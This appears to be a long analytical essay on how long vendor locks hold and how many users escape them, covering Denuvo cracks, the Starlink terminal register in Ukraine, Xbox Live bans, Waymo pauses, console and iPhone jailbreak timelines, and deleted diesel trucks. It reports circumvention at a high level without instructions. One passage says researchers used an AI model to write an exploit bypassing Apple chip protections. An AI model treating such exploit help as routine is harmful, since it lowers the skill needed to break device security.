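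By Volckmann's figures, a break that early would cost a publisher about a fifth of the game's revenue and leave Denuvo protecting almost nothing. The actual loss may be smaller, because the bypass requires people to give a stranger's software deep access to their computers and some players are unwilling to do that, as VGC's *Denuvo sues game hacker for releasing ‘cracks’ for 26 games* (2026) notes. Those players have to wait for an ordinary crack or buy the game.

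Irdeto has responded with stricter activation. Some games from the publisher 2K, including *NBA 2K26*, reportedly now use a token that expires after 14 days, according to VGC's *As hackers say they've cracked Denuvo DRM*. This brings them closer to tethering, because the player has to keep reconnecting to the server. Someone claiming to speak for the group behind the bypass soon said the group had defeated this check too.

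Denuvo also went to court. In September 2026 it sued an unidentified person known as voices38 over cracks for at least 26 games, and asked for an order that would also cover future games. Tagliaferri (2026) reported in *Causa di Irdeto, DenuvOwO chiude i battenti* that one group shut down after Irdeto's legal action, but cracks kept appearing. In October the court allowed Denuvo nine of the 46 requests it had wanted to make for data that might identify voices38, according to Frank (2026) in *Denuvo gegen Voices38*. Sobiraj (2026) reported in *Denuvo versus voices38* that Denuvo had still not identified voices38 by 28 November. Almost eleven weeks had then passed since the complaint, which is nearly the whole period in which a crack does much harm to a new game.

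The publisher IO Interactive added Denuvo to *007 First Light* days before release and removed it about two months later, according to TechSpot's *007 First Light drops Denuvo from Steam version* (2026). The company gave no reason. By then the game had probably made most of its early sales, so removing Denuvo would have made sense whether or not it had worked.

It is too early to say that Denuvo is finished. Vice raised that possibility years ago, when games were being cracked within hours of release, but most of the games in Volckmann's sample went uncracked for their first twelve weeks. Irdeto says it is working on stronger versions.

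### How long a lock has to hold

A lock that someone will eventually break can still prevent most of the harm if most of it would come early. By Volckmann's figures, a lock that lasts six weeks prevents about three quarters of a game's losses to piracy, and a twelve-week lock prevents nearly all of them. But an iPhone may be worth stealing for five years. If the risk of theft stayed constant over that time, a twelve-week lock would cover less than 5 percent of the risk.

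Delay can also be enough when a better remedy is on the way. Samsung's block on charging the Galaxy Note 7 had to hold only until owners returned their phones. A workaround found after a year would have done little harm if nearly all the phones had been returned by then. A vendor with no permanent remedy has to keep the lock working for as long as people use the product.

A game publisher has another advantage over a phone maker: it can put a new version of the lock in each new release. A phone maker must keep protecting phones it sold years ago, including those with flaws in a part of the chip that no update can change. But the publisher's advantage depends on each new version taking time to break. When one bypass works on nearly everything, a new game can be cracked before it goes on sale, as *Pragmata* was.

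## Products that depend on the vendor's servers

Unlike an activated product, a tethered product stops working if it goes too long without contact with the vendor's servers. Tethering takes two forms, depending on what the server provides.

In permission tethering, the server only authorizes the product to run, and the product does all the work. In service tethering, the server does some of the work, such as carrying a signal, storing recordings or, for a hosted AI model, computing the answer. Both kinds of product stop when the vendor turns off the server, so many owners won't know which kind they have, though the difference matters a great deal to anyone trying to escape the vendor's control.

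### Two versions of one translator

Imagine a pocket translator that comes in two versions. Both need an internet connection and a subscription, and they look the same in use. The first version has all its language software on the device and checks with the vendor's server every morning whether the owner has paid. The second sends each spoken sentence to the server, which translates it and returns the result.

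If someone defeats the payment check on both devices, the first translator keeps translating and never needs the vendor again. The second is just a microphone and a speaker, so its owner has to find another translation service or keep getting the vendor's server to accept the device as a paying customer's.

Owners can also share the one-time cost of escaping the first version, while escaping the second is a recurring cost for each owner. If defeating the first version's check takes $50,000 worth of effort and 100,000 owners use the result, each owner's share is 50 cents, paid once. With the second version, every owner needs a fraudulent account. If an account costs *c* and lasts *t* days before the vendor closes it, escape costs each owner *c*/*t* per day, regardless of how many others do the same. A $20 account that lasts 30 days costs about $240 a year. The vendor can double that by closing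 accounts in half the time, without changing the devices.

The strength of service tethering depends on how hard the server's work is to replace, though. If the second translator's server only looked up phrases in a list, a hobbyist could run a substitute at home. A network of thousands of satellites is among the hardest services to replace.

### The Starlink register

Starlink is the satellite internet service of the American company SpaceX. Its terminal, a small dish, is useless without the network. The Insider's *No connection* reports that after SpaceX cut off Russian troops in Ukraine in February 2026, a pro-war channel posted a video of soldiers using their terminal as a lunch table.

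Both armies had come to rely on Starlink, although SpaceX never officially sold it in Russia. Russian units got terminals through other countries and used accounts in other people's names. According to *The untold story of Ukraine's Starlink crisis* (Khimich, 2026), they were using Starlink for battlefield communications by the end of 2023 and began using it to guide drones on a large scale in December 2025. A drone with a terminal on board is hard to jam, and its operator can steer it in real time from far away. On 27 January 2026 a Russian drone, reportedly controlled through Starlink, hit a passenger train in the Kharkiv region and killed six people.

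SpaceX and Ukraine responded in two steps. The first was a speed limit, in place by 31 January. Terminals lost their connection above roughly 75 to 90 kilometres per hour, just below the cruising speed of the strike drones, according to DroneXL (2026). SpaceX could act within days because it didn't have to identify who was using each terminal. But the limit also affected Ukrainian drones, and it didn't affect Russian command posts because they don't move.

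The second step dealt with the command posts. On 2 February Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, announced a register of approved terminals, which the government called a "whitelist". He described it as the only technical solution, according to the defence ministry's *Ukraine rolls out Starlink terminal verification to counter russian aerial terror*. Ukraine compiles the list, and SpaceX blocks every other terminal in the country at the network level. Soldiers register through a military system, businesses online, and civilians in person at a public service centre. SpaceX cut off unlisted terminals on 5 February, according to OSW (2026), a Polish research institute.

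### What changed at the front

Serhiy Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, called the effect a "catastrophe" for Russian forces and said that assaults had stopped in many areas, according to UNN's *Starlink terminals on the "whitelist" are working*. A source in the General Staff was more restrained, telling Interfax-Ukraine that there were fewer attacks in some areas, according to bne IntelliNews' *Ukraine says Russian frontline activity drops after Starlink terminals blocked* (2026).

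Russian complaints are better evidence, because they were embarrassing to make. The pro-war correspondent Alexander Sladkov wrote that control over parts of the front had returned to its 2022 level. Another reported that most command posts had lost their video feeds. Russia's deputy defence minister said that the shutdown had not affected the country's drone troops. Pro-war bloggers dismissed his statement as stale public relations, but they may have exaggerated the shutdown's effects, since volunteers were raising money for replacement equipment.

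The available numbers are less convincing than the complaints. The Insider reports that the Ukrainian General Staff counted 338 combat engagements on 1 February and no more than 200 on any day from 2 to 8 February. But the average for January and February was around 180 a day, so 1 February was unusual. The drop also came three days before SpaceX cut the terminals off. Ukraine then retook more than 200 square kilometres in under a week by one calculation, or 49 by a more cautious one that covers only part of the area. NATO officials credited the shutdown, but Ukraine had also moved large forces to that part of the front.

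The effect on drones is clearer. Rubikon, a Russian drone centre, had regularly published videos of strikes 50 to 250 kilometres behind the front since late 2025, but it published none in the first weeks of February. Ukrainian soldiers also noticed that one type of drone that had been hitting their supply routes had disappeared. The speed limit probably caused much of this, since it came first and was aimed at those drones.

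The most measured judgement of the effect on ground communications comes from *How Will the Loss of Starlink and Telegram Impact Russia's Military?* (Kolomychenko, 2026), which predicted "inconvenience and inefficiency, but not the collapse of command systems". Russian troops still had radios and fibre-optic cables. On 10 February, Russia's own internet censor also began slowing Telegram, a messaging app that many units used to share coordinates and drone footage. It is therefore hard to tell how much of any later disorder was due to the loss of Starlink.

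Russian forces could replace the service, but only slowly. One Ukrainian specialist said that Russian soldiers on his part of the front had gone back to wired field telephones. Others tried the satellite service of Gazprom, the Russian gas company, which has a longer delay because its satellites orbit much higher. Soldiers complained that its dishes were large, expensive and easily knocked out of position by the wind. Russia would need up to six months to rebuild its chains of command, according to Ukrainian estimates.

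Russia is also building its own low-orbit satellite network, Rassvet, to escape dependence on Starlink, and Ukraine has named 49 firms involved in it, according to *Russia is building Starlink no foreign company can switch off* (Katola, 2026). In September 2026, The Insider reported that sixteen Rassvet satellites had failed to reach their working altitude on schedule.

### Ukrainians cut off by the register

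Ukrainians whose terminals were not yet on the register also lost their connection. Beskrestnov said that the problems in Ukraine's forces involved private terminals whose users had not submitted their details promptly. According to OSW, he also said that the cut-off had caused those forces no serious problems. He was not a neutral judge, because he was the adviser responsible for the matter. TWZ's *Russian Forces In Ukraine Scramble To Overcome Musk's Starlink Restrictions* reports that a Ukrainian soldier told Politico that some unregistered military terminals had stopped working.

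Registering on time took some effort. The first batch contained only terminals submitted by the end of 3 February, the day after the announcement, according to *How to complete Starlink verification* by Ukraine's Ministry of Defence. Later applicants waited up to 48 hours. Power cuts had slowed the public service centres, where queues formed early in the morning. Owners could not check whether a terminal was on the list.

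Still, these mistakes were easy to reverse. Once Ukraine added a terminal to the list, SpaceX could reconnect it remotely. A vendor that can undo its mistakes within two days can reasonably act on incomplete information, at least where a two-day outage does little harm, but at the front such an outage could do a lot of harm.

### Registering through other people

SpaceX's network can check whether a terminal is on the list, but not who is using it, so Russia tried to get terminals registered in other people's names. Within weeks, Ukrainian officials said Russians were blackmailing the families of prisoners of war into registering terminals, and one Russian channel said it knew of 200 successful registrations by paid Ukrainians.

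In a much larger case that emerged in July, Ukraine's security service detained a man in Dnipro whom it suspected of registering more than 1,000 terminals for Russia, and it blocked all the terminals, according to *СБУ викрила масштабну схему активації Starlink для росіян* (Алєксєєв, 2026). In October the service detained an 18-year-old accused of trying to activate 148 terminals, according to 24 Канал's *Намеревался активировать 148 терминалов*. In November Regionews.UA's *Понад 160 Starlink для армії РФ* reported a scheme that had registered more than 160 terminals in the names of Ukrainians, some of them children.

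Not every registered terminal necessarily reached the front. Ракурс's *Российский агент зарегистрировал для оккупантов 27 «Старлинков»* describes a case involving 27 terminals, only one of which later turned up with Russian troops.

The seriousness of a thousand fraudulent registrations depends on how much of Russia's lost access they restored. Ukrainian hackers posing as a registration service said they had located nearly 2,500 Russian terminals. If Russia had only 2,500 before the cut-off, a thousand registrations would restore two-fifths of them, and if it had 10,000, a tenth. Estimates of the number of terminals in Ukraine range from The Record's "more than 50,000" to The Insider's 200,000, so a thousand would be only 0.5 to 2 percent of the total. That percentage understates the problem because most of those terminals belong to people the register was never meant to stop.

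Some of the Dnipro registrations could have worked for more than five months, a long time for a fraudulent account to last. But once investigators found them, the vendor could disable them all at once. A phone maker can't disable phones that no longer contact it. The speed limit should also have made a fraudulently registered terminal much less useful on a fast drone than in a command post.

Khimich argues that a service freely available to civilians cannot reliably keep its military capabilities from malicious users, so a government must either restrict civilian use or accept some abuse. Events since February support this. After the register ended free access, Russia had to obtain access through recruits, whom Ukraine could arrest. This kind of control can also affect legitimate customers. *The real cost of Ukraine's Starshield limits* (Cook, 2026) reports that a speed limit affected Ukraine's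 own military drones in October.

### Scam centres in Myanmar

SpaceX had used the same power against criminals a few months earlier. Compounds near Myanmar's border with Thailand hold thousands of people, many of them trafficked, who are forced to defraud strangers online. In February 2025 Thailand cut off electricity and internet to the area, and the compounds relied more and more on Starlink. In October 2025 SpaceX announced that it had disabled more than 2,500 terminals near suspected scam centres.

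In this case, Starlink was already a substitute for the Thai connections. As a safety measure, cutting off one supplier works best when no comparable supplier is available. Satellite internet has few rivals in a remote border area, but the people running a compound can move to a place with ordinary broadband.

SpaceX had no register to use in Myanmar, so it had to rely on cruder signs such as location. People in Myanmar's conflict areas also use Starlink where the army has cut the internet, and a terminal near a compound could belong to one of them. SpaceX also acted more slowly than in Ukraine, where it imposed the speed limit within days of the attack on the train. It announced the Myanmar shutdown about eight months after WIRED reported in February 2025 that scam compounds were using Starlink. The company had the technical means in both places, so the difference probably lay in how hard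 it was looking for misuse and who was asking it to act.

### Stolen harvesters and modified consoles

A combine harvester does its work in the field, so a remote lock on it is closer to permission tethering. In the spring of 2022, Russian troops took 27 pieces of farm machinery, worth nearly $5 million, from a John Deere dealership in occupied Melitopol. CNN reported in May that some had travelled more than 1,100 kilometres to Chechnya. Their location signals showed where they were, and a remote lock prevented the thieves from starting them.

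The lock worked, at least at first, but the thieves had machines that could harvest grain once it was bypassed. A contact of CNN's in Melitopol said the thieves had apparently found consultants in Russia who were trying to bypass it, and that they could make money from the parts even if the consultants failed. SpaceX's control over a terminal does not weaken in this way, because a stolen dish still needs a satellite signal, which modifying the dish cannot provide.

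Owners of Microsoft's Xbox 360 console could play games from discs without a connection, but needed the company's Xbox Live service to play against people elsewhere. Some owners modified their consoles to run pirated discs. *Modded Xbox 360s Blocked From Xbox Live* (Jenkins, 2007) reports that Microsoft had begun blocking modified consoles from the service by May 2007. Microsoft carried out a widely publicised wave of bans against modified consoles in November 2009.

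Microsoft said only that it had acted against "a small percentage" of consoles. Press estimates ran from 600,000 to one million players, according to Digital Trends, or 3 to 5 percent of the service's 20 million members. Engadget's *Whitten* (2009) quotes Marc Whitten, who ran Xbox Live, as saying "It wasn't a million people", but he didn't offer another number. EFF, an American digital-rights group, took the many excluded consoles for sale online as a sign that the total was still large.

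None of these figures measures how many consoles people had modified, because Microsoft could exclude only those that connected to Xbox Live and that it recognised as modified. Just over two in three Xbox 360 owners used Xbox Live at the time, according to GamesBeat's *Microsoft's Xbox Live chief on banning modders*, so up to a third of owners would have lost nothing if Microsoft had excluded them.

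Game Developer (2009) notes that the excluded consoles still played games offline, including pirated ones. The exclusion still worked against online cheating, because an excluded console could no longer reach other players. But it only made piracy more expensive, since an owner who wanted both free games and online play now needed two consoles or a way to get back online. The Independent's *Xbox Live boots pirate videogame players* reports that one seller in San Francisco offered to trade a banned console for one that Microsoft had not banned.

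Excluding users also reduces the vendor's influence over them. Console owners on Xbox Live have a reason to follow Microsoft's rules because they can lose the service. Once Microsoft has cut them off, it has little left to threaten them with. This loss of influence matters more for a dangerous product than for a games console, because the vendor may later need to send a safety fix to the same device.

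### When the vendor keeps the product

Waymo, Google's sister company, keeps and operates its driverless taxis and sells only rides, so no private owner can refuse an update or modify the software. The driving software runs mostly in the car, so Waymo's control comes more from keeping the cars than from tethering. All three shares in the coverage formula should be close to 1, because updates reach nearly every car, Waymo installs them, and nobody reverses them.

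On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo, which said nobody was hurt, then paused driverless freeway rides across the country for the second time that year, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). By the end of the month it had issued two safety recalls, one of which still had no fix, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

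If a recall came without a fix, the owner of an ordinary car would have to choose between driving it with the fault and not driving it. Waymo makes that choice for its whole fleet. It can also stop only the dangerous use, as when it suspended freeway rides but continued to give more than half a million rides a week on city streets. Most important, it can stop the cars or restrict their use before anyone understands the fault. An operator can therefore end the danger on the day it decides to, without a wait like the 28 months before the Autopilot recall.

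Despite its full control, however, Waymo still had to work out what was wrong. The school-bus violations showed that a fix can reach every car and still not work well enough. Waymo also paused freeway driving twice in one year, which suggests that it is hard to know when to resume.

Passengers can still escape by substitution, and during a pause they have to, so even a vendor that can stop all its products at once has to consider what people will use instead. Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles found 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. If that applied on freeways, and every passenger switched to a car with a human driver, a pause would reduce injury crashes only if the fault had made Waymo's cars more than about 5.6 times as likely as usual to have one (1 ÷ 0.18). But the figure may not hold for freeways, and some passengers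 would take a Waymo by slower streets or stay at home.

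## How long device locks last before someone breaks them

Waymo keeps its cars, but most vendors hand the product to a buyer, who can then examine its lock for years. The date of the first public break is only a rough measure of the lock's strength, but it is fairly easy to find because people who break locks tend to announce it.

### Why one break affects every unit

Every unit of a product shares the same design, so a flaw in one is usually present in all of them. *Console Hacking 2010* (bushing, marcan and sven, 2010) counted more than 145 million Wiis, Xbox 360s and PlayStation 3s sold in the previous few years. A flaw found in one PlayStation 3 was probably present in about 35 million.

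How long a flaw matters depends on where it is. Suppose 100 million phones share a flaw. If it is in software that can be updated, an update that reaches 98 percent of the phones would leave 2 million exposed. If it is in the chip's permanent code, the number exposed falls only as people stop using the phones. If owners retire 15 percent of the remaining phones each year, 52 million are still in use after four years.

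Such flaws are rare. In 2019 a researcher published one that affected iPhones from the 4S to the X. MacRumors (2019) reported that hundreds of millions of devices had the flaw and that the previous public flaw of this kind dated from 2010.

### Times to first break

Michael Steil, who had worked on running the free operating system Linux on the first Xbox, compiled a table of the first breaks of device locks for a 2007 conference talk and updated it in *Playstation 3 Hacking* (2010). The table below takes its times and motives up to 2010 from Steil and adds three later cases. "Own software" means programs that hobbyists write or adapt.

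| Product | Launch | Time to first break | Main motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| d-box 2 (pay-TV receiver) | 2000 | 3 months | Linux |
| GameCube | 2001 | 12 months | Own software |
| Xbox | 2001 | 4 months | Linux, own software |
| iPod | 2001 | Under 12 months | Linux |
| Nintendo DS | 2004 | 6 months | Own software |
| PlayStation Portable | 2004 | 2 months | Own software |
| Xbox 360 | 2005 | 12 months | Linux, own software |
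| PlayStation 3 | 2006 | Almost 4 years | Copied games |
| Wii | 2006 | 1 month | Linux |
| Apple TV | 2007 | 2 weeks | Linux |
| iPhone | 2007 | 11 days | Own software, use on other phone networks |
| iPad | 2010 | 1 day | Own software |
| Xbox One | 2013 | 12 years 4 months | Security research |
| iOS 26, on older devices only | 2025 | 326 days | Own software |
| iPhone Duo | 2026 | Hours, but with no public release | Security research |

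The locks on six of the twelve devices launched up to 2010 lasted three months or less, and only the PlayStation 3's lasted more than a year. Typical locks probably lasted somewhat longer, because the list leaves out devices whose locks nobody broke.

The individual times are also less exact than they look. Steil listed the iPhone as broken after a month in the 2007 version of his table and after 11 days in the 2010 version. The Xbox 360's time depends on what counts as a break. People had already modified its disc drive to accept copied games in 2006, but Steil counted only the later break that let the console run other software. One reader objected that the table treats very different breaks as equal. Hackers permanently defeated the first Xbox's whole chain of signature checks, whereas Microsoft could fix the Xbox 360's flaw with an update.

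### The Xbox One

Microsoft released the Xbox One in November 2013. The security researcher Markus Gaasedelen presented the first break of the console at a conference in Orlando in March 2026, according to Windows Report's *Xbox One Security Streak Broken After Console Reportedly Hacked* (2026). TechSpot (2026) called it the first public, reproducible breach of the console's hardware defences.

The flaw is in permanent code, so Microsoft cannot repair it on consoles it has already sold. But the break works only on the original 2013 model and requires several modifications to the circuit board (Pure Xbox, 2026). Someone has to do that work on every console, whereas other people could use the workaround Zittrain described by double-clicking an icon.

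The timing also limits the damage to Microsoft. The Xbox One's successor had been on sale since November 2020, so the lock had held through the years when Microsoft sold most of its Xbox Ones.

### iPhones, from days to years

Jailbreaking means breaking an iPhone's lock so that it will run software Apple hasn't approved. It was popular in the early years, and iDownloadBlog's *With iOS 26 over the horizon*, an essay by someone who had used jailbroken devices for 15 years, says that a jailbreak for each new version of iOS used to arrive quickly. From around iOS 9, in 2015, the waits grew longer. In 2020, developers released a jailbreak that worked on every iPhone then running the latest software. Vice reported that no jailbreak had done this at launch since iOS 10.

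The 2019 chip flaw let people keep jailbreaking older iPhones, but Apple left those phones out of iOS 17 in 2023. By mid-2025, no public jailbreak existed for any version newer than iOS 16, and iDownloadBlog declared jailbreaking "officially a thing of the past".

That was premature. In June 2026, TechSpot's *The first unpatchable iPhone exploit in six years* (2026) reported a new permanent flaw in older chips that could still run Apple's latest software. In August, developers released the first public jailbreak of iOS 26, according to MacRumors (2026). Among iPhones, it worked only on the iPhone 11 models and the 2020 iPhone SE, and only if they still ran one of the first two releases of iOS 26. Owners who had installed later updates generally could not go back to those releases, because Apple no longer approved them for installation.

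Newer phones were even harder to jailbreak. iClarified's *iPhone Jailbreak Guide* (2026), updated that August, listed no public jailbreak for the iPhone 16 or 17. For the iPhone 12 to 15, it listed one only for software from early 2024 or earlier.

In October 2026, the security company Calif broke the lock on an iPhone 18 Pro on stage in Paris. The phone ran iOS 27.0.1, and the jailbreak survived a restart, which nobody had shown on a current iPhone since iOS 9, according to WinFuture's *iOS 27-Hack* (2026). GadgetBond's *iPhone Duo jailbroken just hours after release* (2026) reports that Calif broke the lock on the folding iPhone Duo within hours of its release on 23 October. Calif could do this because its existing jailbreak worked on the new phone almost unchanged.

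MacTechNews' *Neuer persistenter, untethered Jailbreak für iOS demonstriert* reports that Calif said it would not release the jailbreak, and that Apple's iOS 27.2 update had closed most of the flaws. But an update may not remove a jailbreak that is already on a phone. In November, AppleInsider's *Apple's Lockdown Mode thwarted by a new persistent iPhone jailbreak* (2026) described a demonstration in which the jailbreak survived the update to iOS 27.2, even with Apple's optional high-security mode turned on.

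In late 2026, owners of current iPhones have no public jailbreak to install, but at least one company has had a working one. Apple's defences therefore probably don't explain the whole decline, though they have certainly helped. iDownloadBlog describes years of "relentless hardening" that made jailbreaks much more laborious to build, and Apple added further protection against a common class of flaw with the iPhone 17.

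People also keep breaks private because they can earn more that way. Apple says the attacks that spyware companies use against iPhones cost millions of dollars (quoted in Willison, 2025). Someone who finds such valuable flaws can sell them or report them to Apple for a reward. Releasing them in a public jailbreak earns little, and Apple soon studies the jailbreak and fixes the flaws it relies on. One exception is the chip flaw published in June 2026. The company that published it sells hacking tools to governments, according to *A new unpatchable flaw in Apple chips opens the door* (Belic, 2026). Perhaps a flaw in chips that old was no longer worth much to the company's customers.

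Fewer owners now want a jailbreak, too. Apple added widgets, a customisable lock screen and other features that people once jailbroke their phones to get, and it hired some of the developers who had made the jailbreak versions. Bada (2026), in *La renaissance du jailbreak*, asks who still needs to jailbreak a phone now that European Union rules have partly opened the iPhone. If demand has this much effect on how long a lock lasts, a vendor might protect its lock by giving hobbyists some of what they want.

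### The PlayStation 3 and Linux

Steil had made a stronger version of that argument about consoles. It has four premises:

1. Few people have the skill to break a well-made lock for the first time.
2. Most of them want to run Linux or their own software, and have little interest in copied games.
3. They mostly leave a device alone if the vendor already lets them do this.
4. Once they break a lock, other people use their work to run copied games.

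If these are true, a vendor that shuts hobbyists out brings on the piracy it built the lock to prevent.

The main evidence is the PlayStation 3. Sony launched it in 2006 with an option called Other OS, which let owners install Linux without giving them access to the whole machine. In September 2009 Sony brought out a slimmer model without the option. In January 2010 the hacker George Hotz announced a partial attack that did not lead to a working break. In April Sony released an update, required for online play, that removed Linux from the older consoles too. In August an Australian company announced a device for running copied games, which Sony soon blocked with another update. On 29 December the hacking team fail0verflow presented a much deeper break. Sony could hardly repair it without making existing games unplayable, according to GamesIndustry.biz's *Hackers destroy PS3 security in response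 to OtherOS removal*.

The PlayStation 3's lock lasted almost four years from launch, but only 11 months from the first model without Linux. The lock on the Xbox 360, which never officially supported Linux, lasted about 12 months. Fail0verflow gave the removal of Linux as its motive, and Steil suggested that the PlayStation 3's lock might never have been broken if Sony had kept Linux.

Rob Fahey, in GamesIndustry.biz's *Deep Insecurity*, found this too idealistic, because plenty of people had been trying to break the console while it still ran Linux, many of them to make money from piracy. He accepted that attacks intensified after the removal of Linux, and thought the commercial pirates had lacked the skill to succeed alone. But the first working break came from a company selling a product. Steil conceded that piracy seemed to have been a key motive for that break, but suggested that Hotz's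 work might have helped.

The order of events also complicates the argument. Hotz attacked the console before Sony removed Linux from the older models, and his attack was one reason Sony removed it. Steil replied that Hotz had started only after the slim model appeared without Linux. Another reader thought Hotz simply wanted to be first. Linux also gave attackers a place to start exploring the console, so letting hobbyists run it may make them less eager to break the lock but make breaking it easier for anyone who still wants to.

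Evidence about motives is weak because most of it comes from the people who broke the locks, and they have legal and personal reasons to deny any interest in piracy. One anonymous reader of Steil's post claimed to have written code that broke a lock to enable piracy, and to have added restrictions on copied games only as legal cover. Another reader, apparently Felix Domke, who had helped to break the Xbox 360, replied that finding a first break depends too much on luck to attract investors, so companies would rather wait for a hobbyist to succeed and then sell the result. That is plausible, but it doesn't fit the PlayStation 3 well.

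Most of all, the sample is tiny. The PlayStation 3 is the only console in Steil's table that came with a built-in option to install Linux. Sony had also sold a Linux kit for the PlayStation 2, but Steil gives no time for that console's first break. The Xbox One is a partial second case, because from 2016 Microsoft let owners switch it into a mode that ran their own programs. But by then it had already gone more than two years without a public break, and its security was much better than earlier consoles', so we can't tell how much the new mode contributed to its lasting another ten years.

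I would guess that Linux support helped Sony's lock last somewhat longer, mainly because even a sceptic like Fahey saw attacks increase after Sony removed it. It also cost Sony little to provide, since very few owners used it. It is unclear whether it delayed the break by six months or three years.

The same policy may delay attacks for less time in future, because AI is making the necessary skill less rare. Calif used AI models, including some from Anthropic, to look for flaws in Apple's software. In May 2026 its researchers had spent five days using Anthropic's Mythos Preview to write an attack that got past the protections of Apple's M5 computer chip. Calif's staff are experts, so this doesn't show that a novice could do the same. But if pirates can get such help, they will have less need to wait for hobbyists.

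### What a long-lived lock shows

A lock can go unbroken for years because it is strong, because few people attack it, or because those who succeed keep quiet. A simple formula shows why the public record can't separate these:

public breaks per year = *a* × *p* × *q*

Here *a* is the number of serious attempts each year, *p* is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and *q* is the chance that whoever succeeds tells the public. Outsiders rarely know any of the three, because people seldom announce failures and may have good reasons to hide a success.

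Even if everyone who breaks a lock goes public, twelve years without a reported break don't show how likely each attempt was to succeed. A lock that faces 100 attempts a year, each with a 0.1 percent chance of success, has about a 29 percent chance of lasting as long as the Xbox One did. A lock that faces only two attempts a year, each with a 5 percent chance, has nearly the same odds of lasting that long, although each attempt is fifty times as likely to succeed.

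Some older consoles also went unbroken for longer than their security would suggest. The GameCube had rather weak security but lasted a year, which Steil attributed to hackers being busy with the more powerful Xbox. After four years without a break, the PlayStation 3 looked like the strongest console of its generation. Then fail0verflow broke it using a basic mistake by Sony, which made it look like the most vulnerable.

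The Xbox One's record is more impressive because its design was better and the eventual break took so much work. But Gaasedelen said many people had dismissed the task as impossible. A reputation like that can last longer because it discourages people from trying.

The record does show that owners with physical access to a device don't always break its lock within months. If a vendor is worried only about ordinary owners, it makes little difference whether a lock lasts because it is strong or because few people have tried to break it, as long as no easy break becomes public. But the difference matters a great deal if the vendor is worried about a government or a criminal group, which would keep a break secret. On 26 October 2026, for example, Apple released a fix for a flaw in older iPhones that it said attackers might already have used against selected targets.

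## How many users escape once a lock is broken

The most capable attacker determines when a lock is first broken, but how much control the vendor loses depends on what everyone else does afterwards. The Wii's lock lasted a month, yet four years later only about one console in 73 was running homebrew, the software hobbyists had written for it.

As a formula, the escape rate is:

e = escaped products in use ÷ all products in use

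It is hard to find out how many owners have escaped and how many products are in use. Owners who escape have reasons to keep quiet about it, and vendors seldom publish what they know. Researchers often have to use total sales in place of products in use, which makes the escape rate too low, and they may also have to count everyone who has ever escaped, which makes it too high.

### The measured rates

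Most people who have published figures had a stake in the answer. Bushing and colleagues, who counted the Wii's homebrew users, were console hackers. DoveRunner, which published rates for phones owned or managed by companies, sells security for phone apps. The highest rate comes from *Tampered Diesel Pickup Trucks* (2020), in which enforcement staff at the US Environmental Protection Agency counted trucks that had lost their emissions controls.

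| Product | Date | Escaped | Out of | Escape rate | Who counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nintendo Wii | December 2010 | About 1 million | 73 million consoles | 1.4% | Console hackers |
| Android phones in company fleets | About 2025 | 1 in 400 | Phones in company fleets | 0.25% | A seller of app security |
| iPhones in company fleets | About 2025 | 1 in 2,500 | Phones in company fleets | 0.04% | A seller of app security |
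| Heavy diesel pickups in the United States | 2009 to 2019 | 557,478 | 3.8 million trucks from model year 2003 or later | 15% | The regulator's enforcement staff |

The Wii figure probably understates escape, because it leaves out people who modified their consoles only to play copied games. The hackers had some reason to prefer a large figure, since it showed demand for homebrew, but even the one they gave is small. About 30 million of the consoles had a permanent flaw. Even if every homebrew user owned one of those, about 29 million other owners of flawed consoles didn't use homebrew.

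There is no dependable figure for iPhones in the years when jailbreaking was most popular. The 0.04 percent in the table is for company phones after jailbreaking declined. Company phones are a poor guide to private ones because an employee who modifies a work phone may lose access to work email or get into trouble with the employer. DoveRunner also gives an overall rate of 0.1 percent, which fits its other two rates if about 29 percent of the phones ran Android. All three rates would miss modifications that users successfully hide.

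### Altered apps on intact iPhones

A low jailbreak rate can also mislead because some owners get unapproved software onto an iPhone without breaking its lock. Researchers at the University of Cambridge have studied the online markets that supply this software, starting with Android. *ModZoo* (Saavedra, Dutta and colleagues, 2024) analysed more than 146,000 Android apps from 13 markets and found that about 90 percent differed from the official versions. By September 2025 the researchers had also collected more than 40,000 iPhone apps, according to the security research blog Light Blue Touchpaper (2025).

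*iOSModZoo* (2026) found 89 markets for altered iPhone apps and followed the nine most popular for 11 months. Of the altered apps, 29 percent were paid apps offered for free, and just three markets reported 1.12 billion downloads of these. Many others unlocked subscriptions or in-game items that the official app charges for.

One user can make many downloads, so 1.12 billion downloads could mean about 22 million users at 50 downloads each, or about 2 million at 500 each, counting new versions of the same app. The markets supplied the download counts themselves and may have inflated them. Still, at DoveRunner's rate, only 400,000 of every billion iPhones in use would be jailbroken, so altered apps could easily be the more common form of escape.

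Apple no longer decides which apps these users run, but it still decides which versions of iOS they can install. Security scanners classified more than 1 percent of the altered apps in the markets as malicious, compared with less than 0.03 percent of apps in the App Store. Some markets could also extract private data from a customer's phone and install apps on it remotely, which gave them powers similar to Apple's.

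### Half a million diesel pickups

Diesel engines produce fine soot and nitrogen oxides (NOx), which contribute to smog. American law requires manufacturers to fit controls that remove most of both and prohibits anyone from disabling them or selling parts for that purpose. Mechanics call removing the controls completely "deleting" a truck. The manufacturer maintains this lock partly on the public's behalf, because a deleted truck mostly harms people other than its owner.

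The EPA based its estimate on about five years of civil investigations. It looked only at pickups weighing 8,500 to 14,000 pounds fully loaded, a class in which deleting seemed especially common. Deleting such a truck almost always involves altered engine software, and the sellers usually lock each copy to one truck at a time, so the EPA counted each copy sold as one deleted truck.

Investigators knew of 57 product lines. They had sales figures from the manufacturer for 18 and from distributors for 27, but none for the other 12. A distributor's records cover only part of a product's sales, so the EPA assumed that they covered 25, 50 or 75 percent, depending on how many other sellers offered the product, and scaled the figures up.

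| | Confirmed sales only | With scaled-up figures |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted trucks | 352,109 | 557,478 |
| Share of all heavy diesel pickups | 6% | 10% |
| Share of those from model year 2003 or later | 9% | 15% |
| Extra NOx over the trucks' remaining lives | 347,867 tons | 570,423 tons |
| Extra soot over the trucks' remaining lives | 3,524 tons | 5,407 tons |

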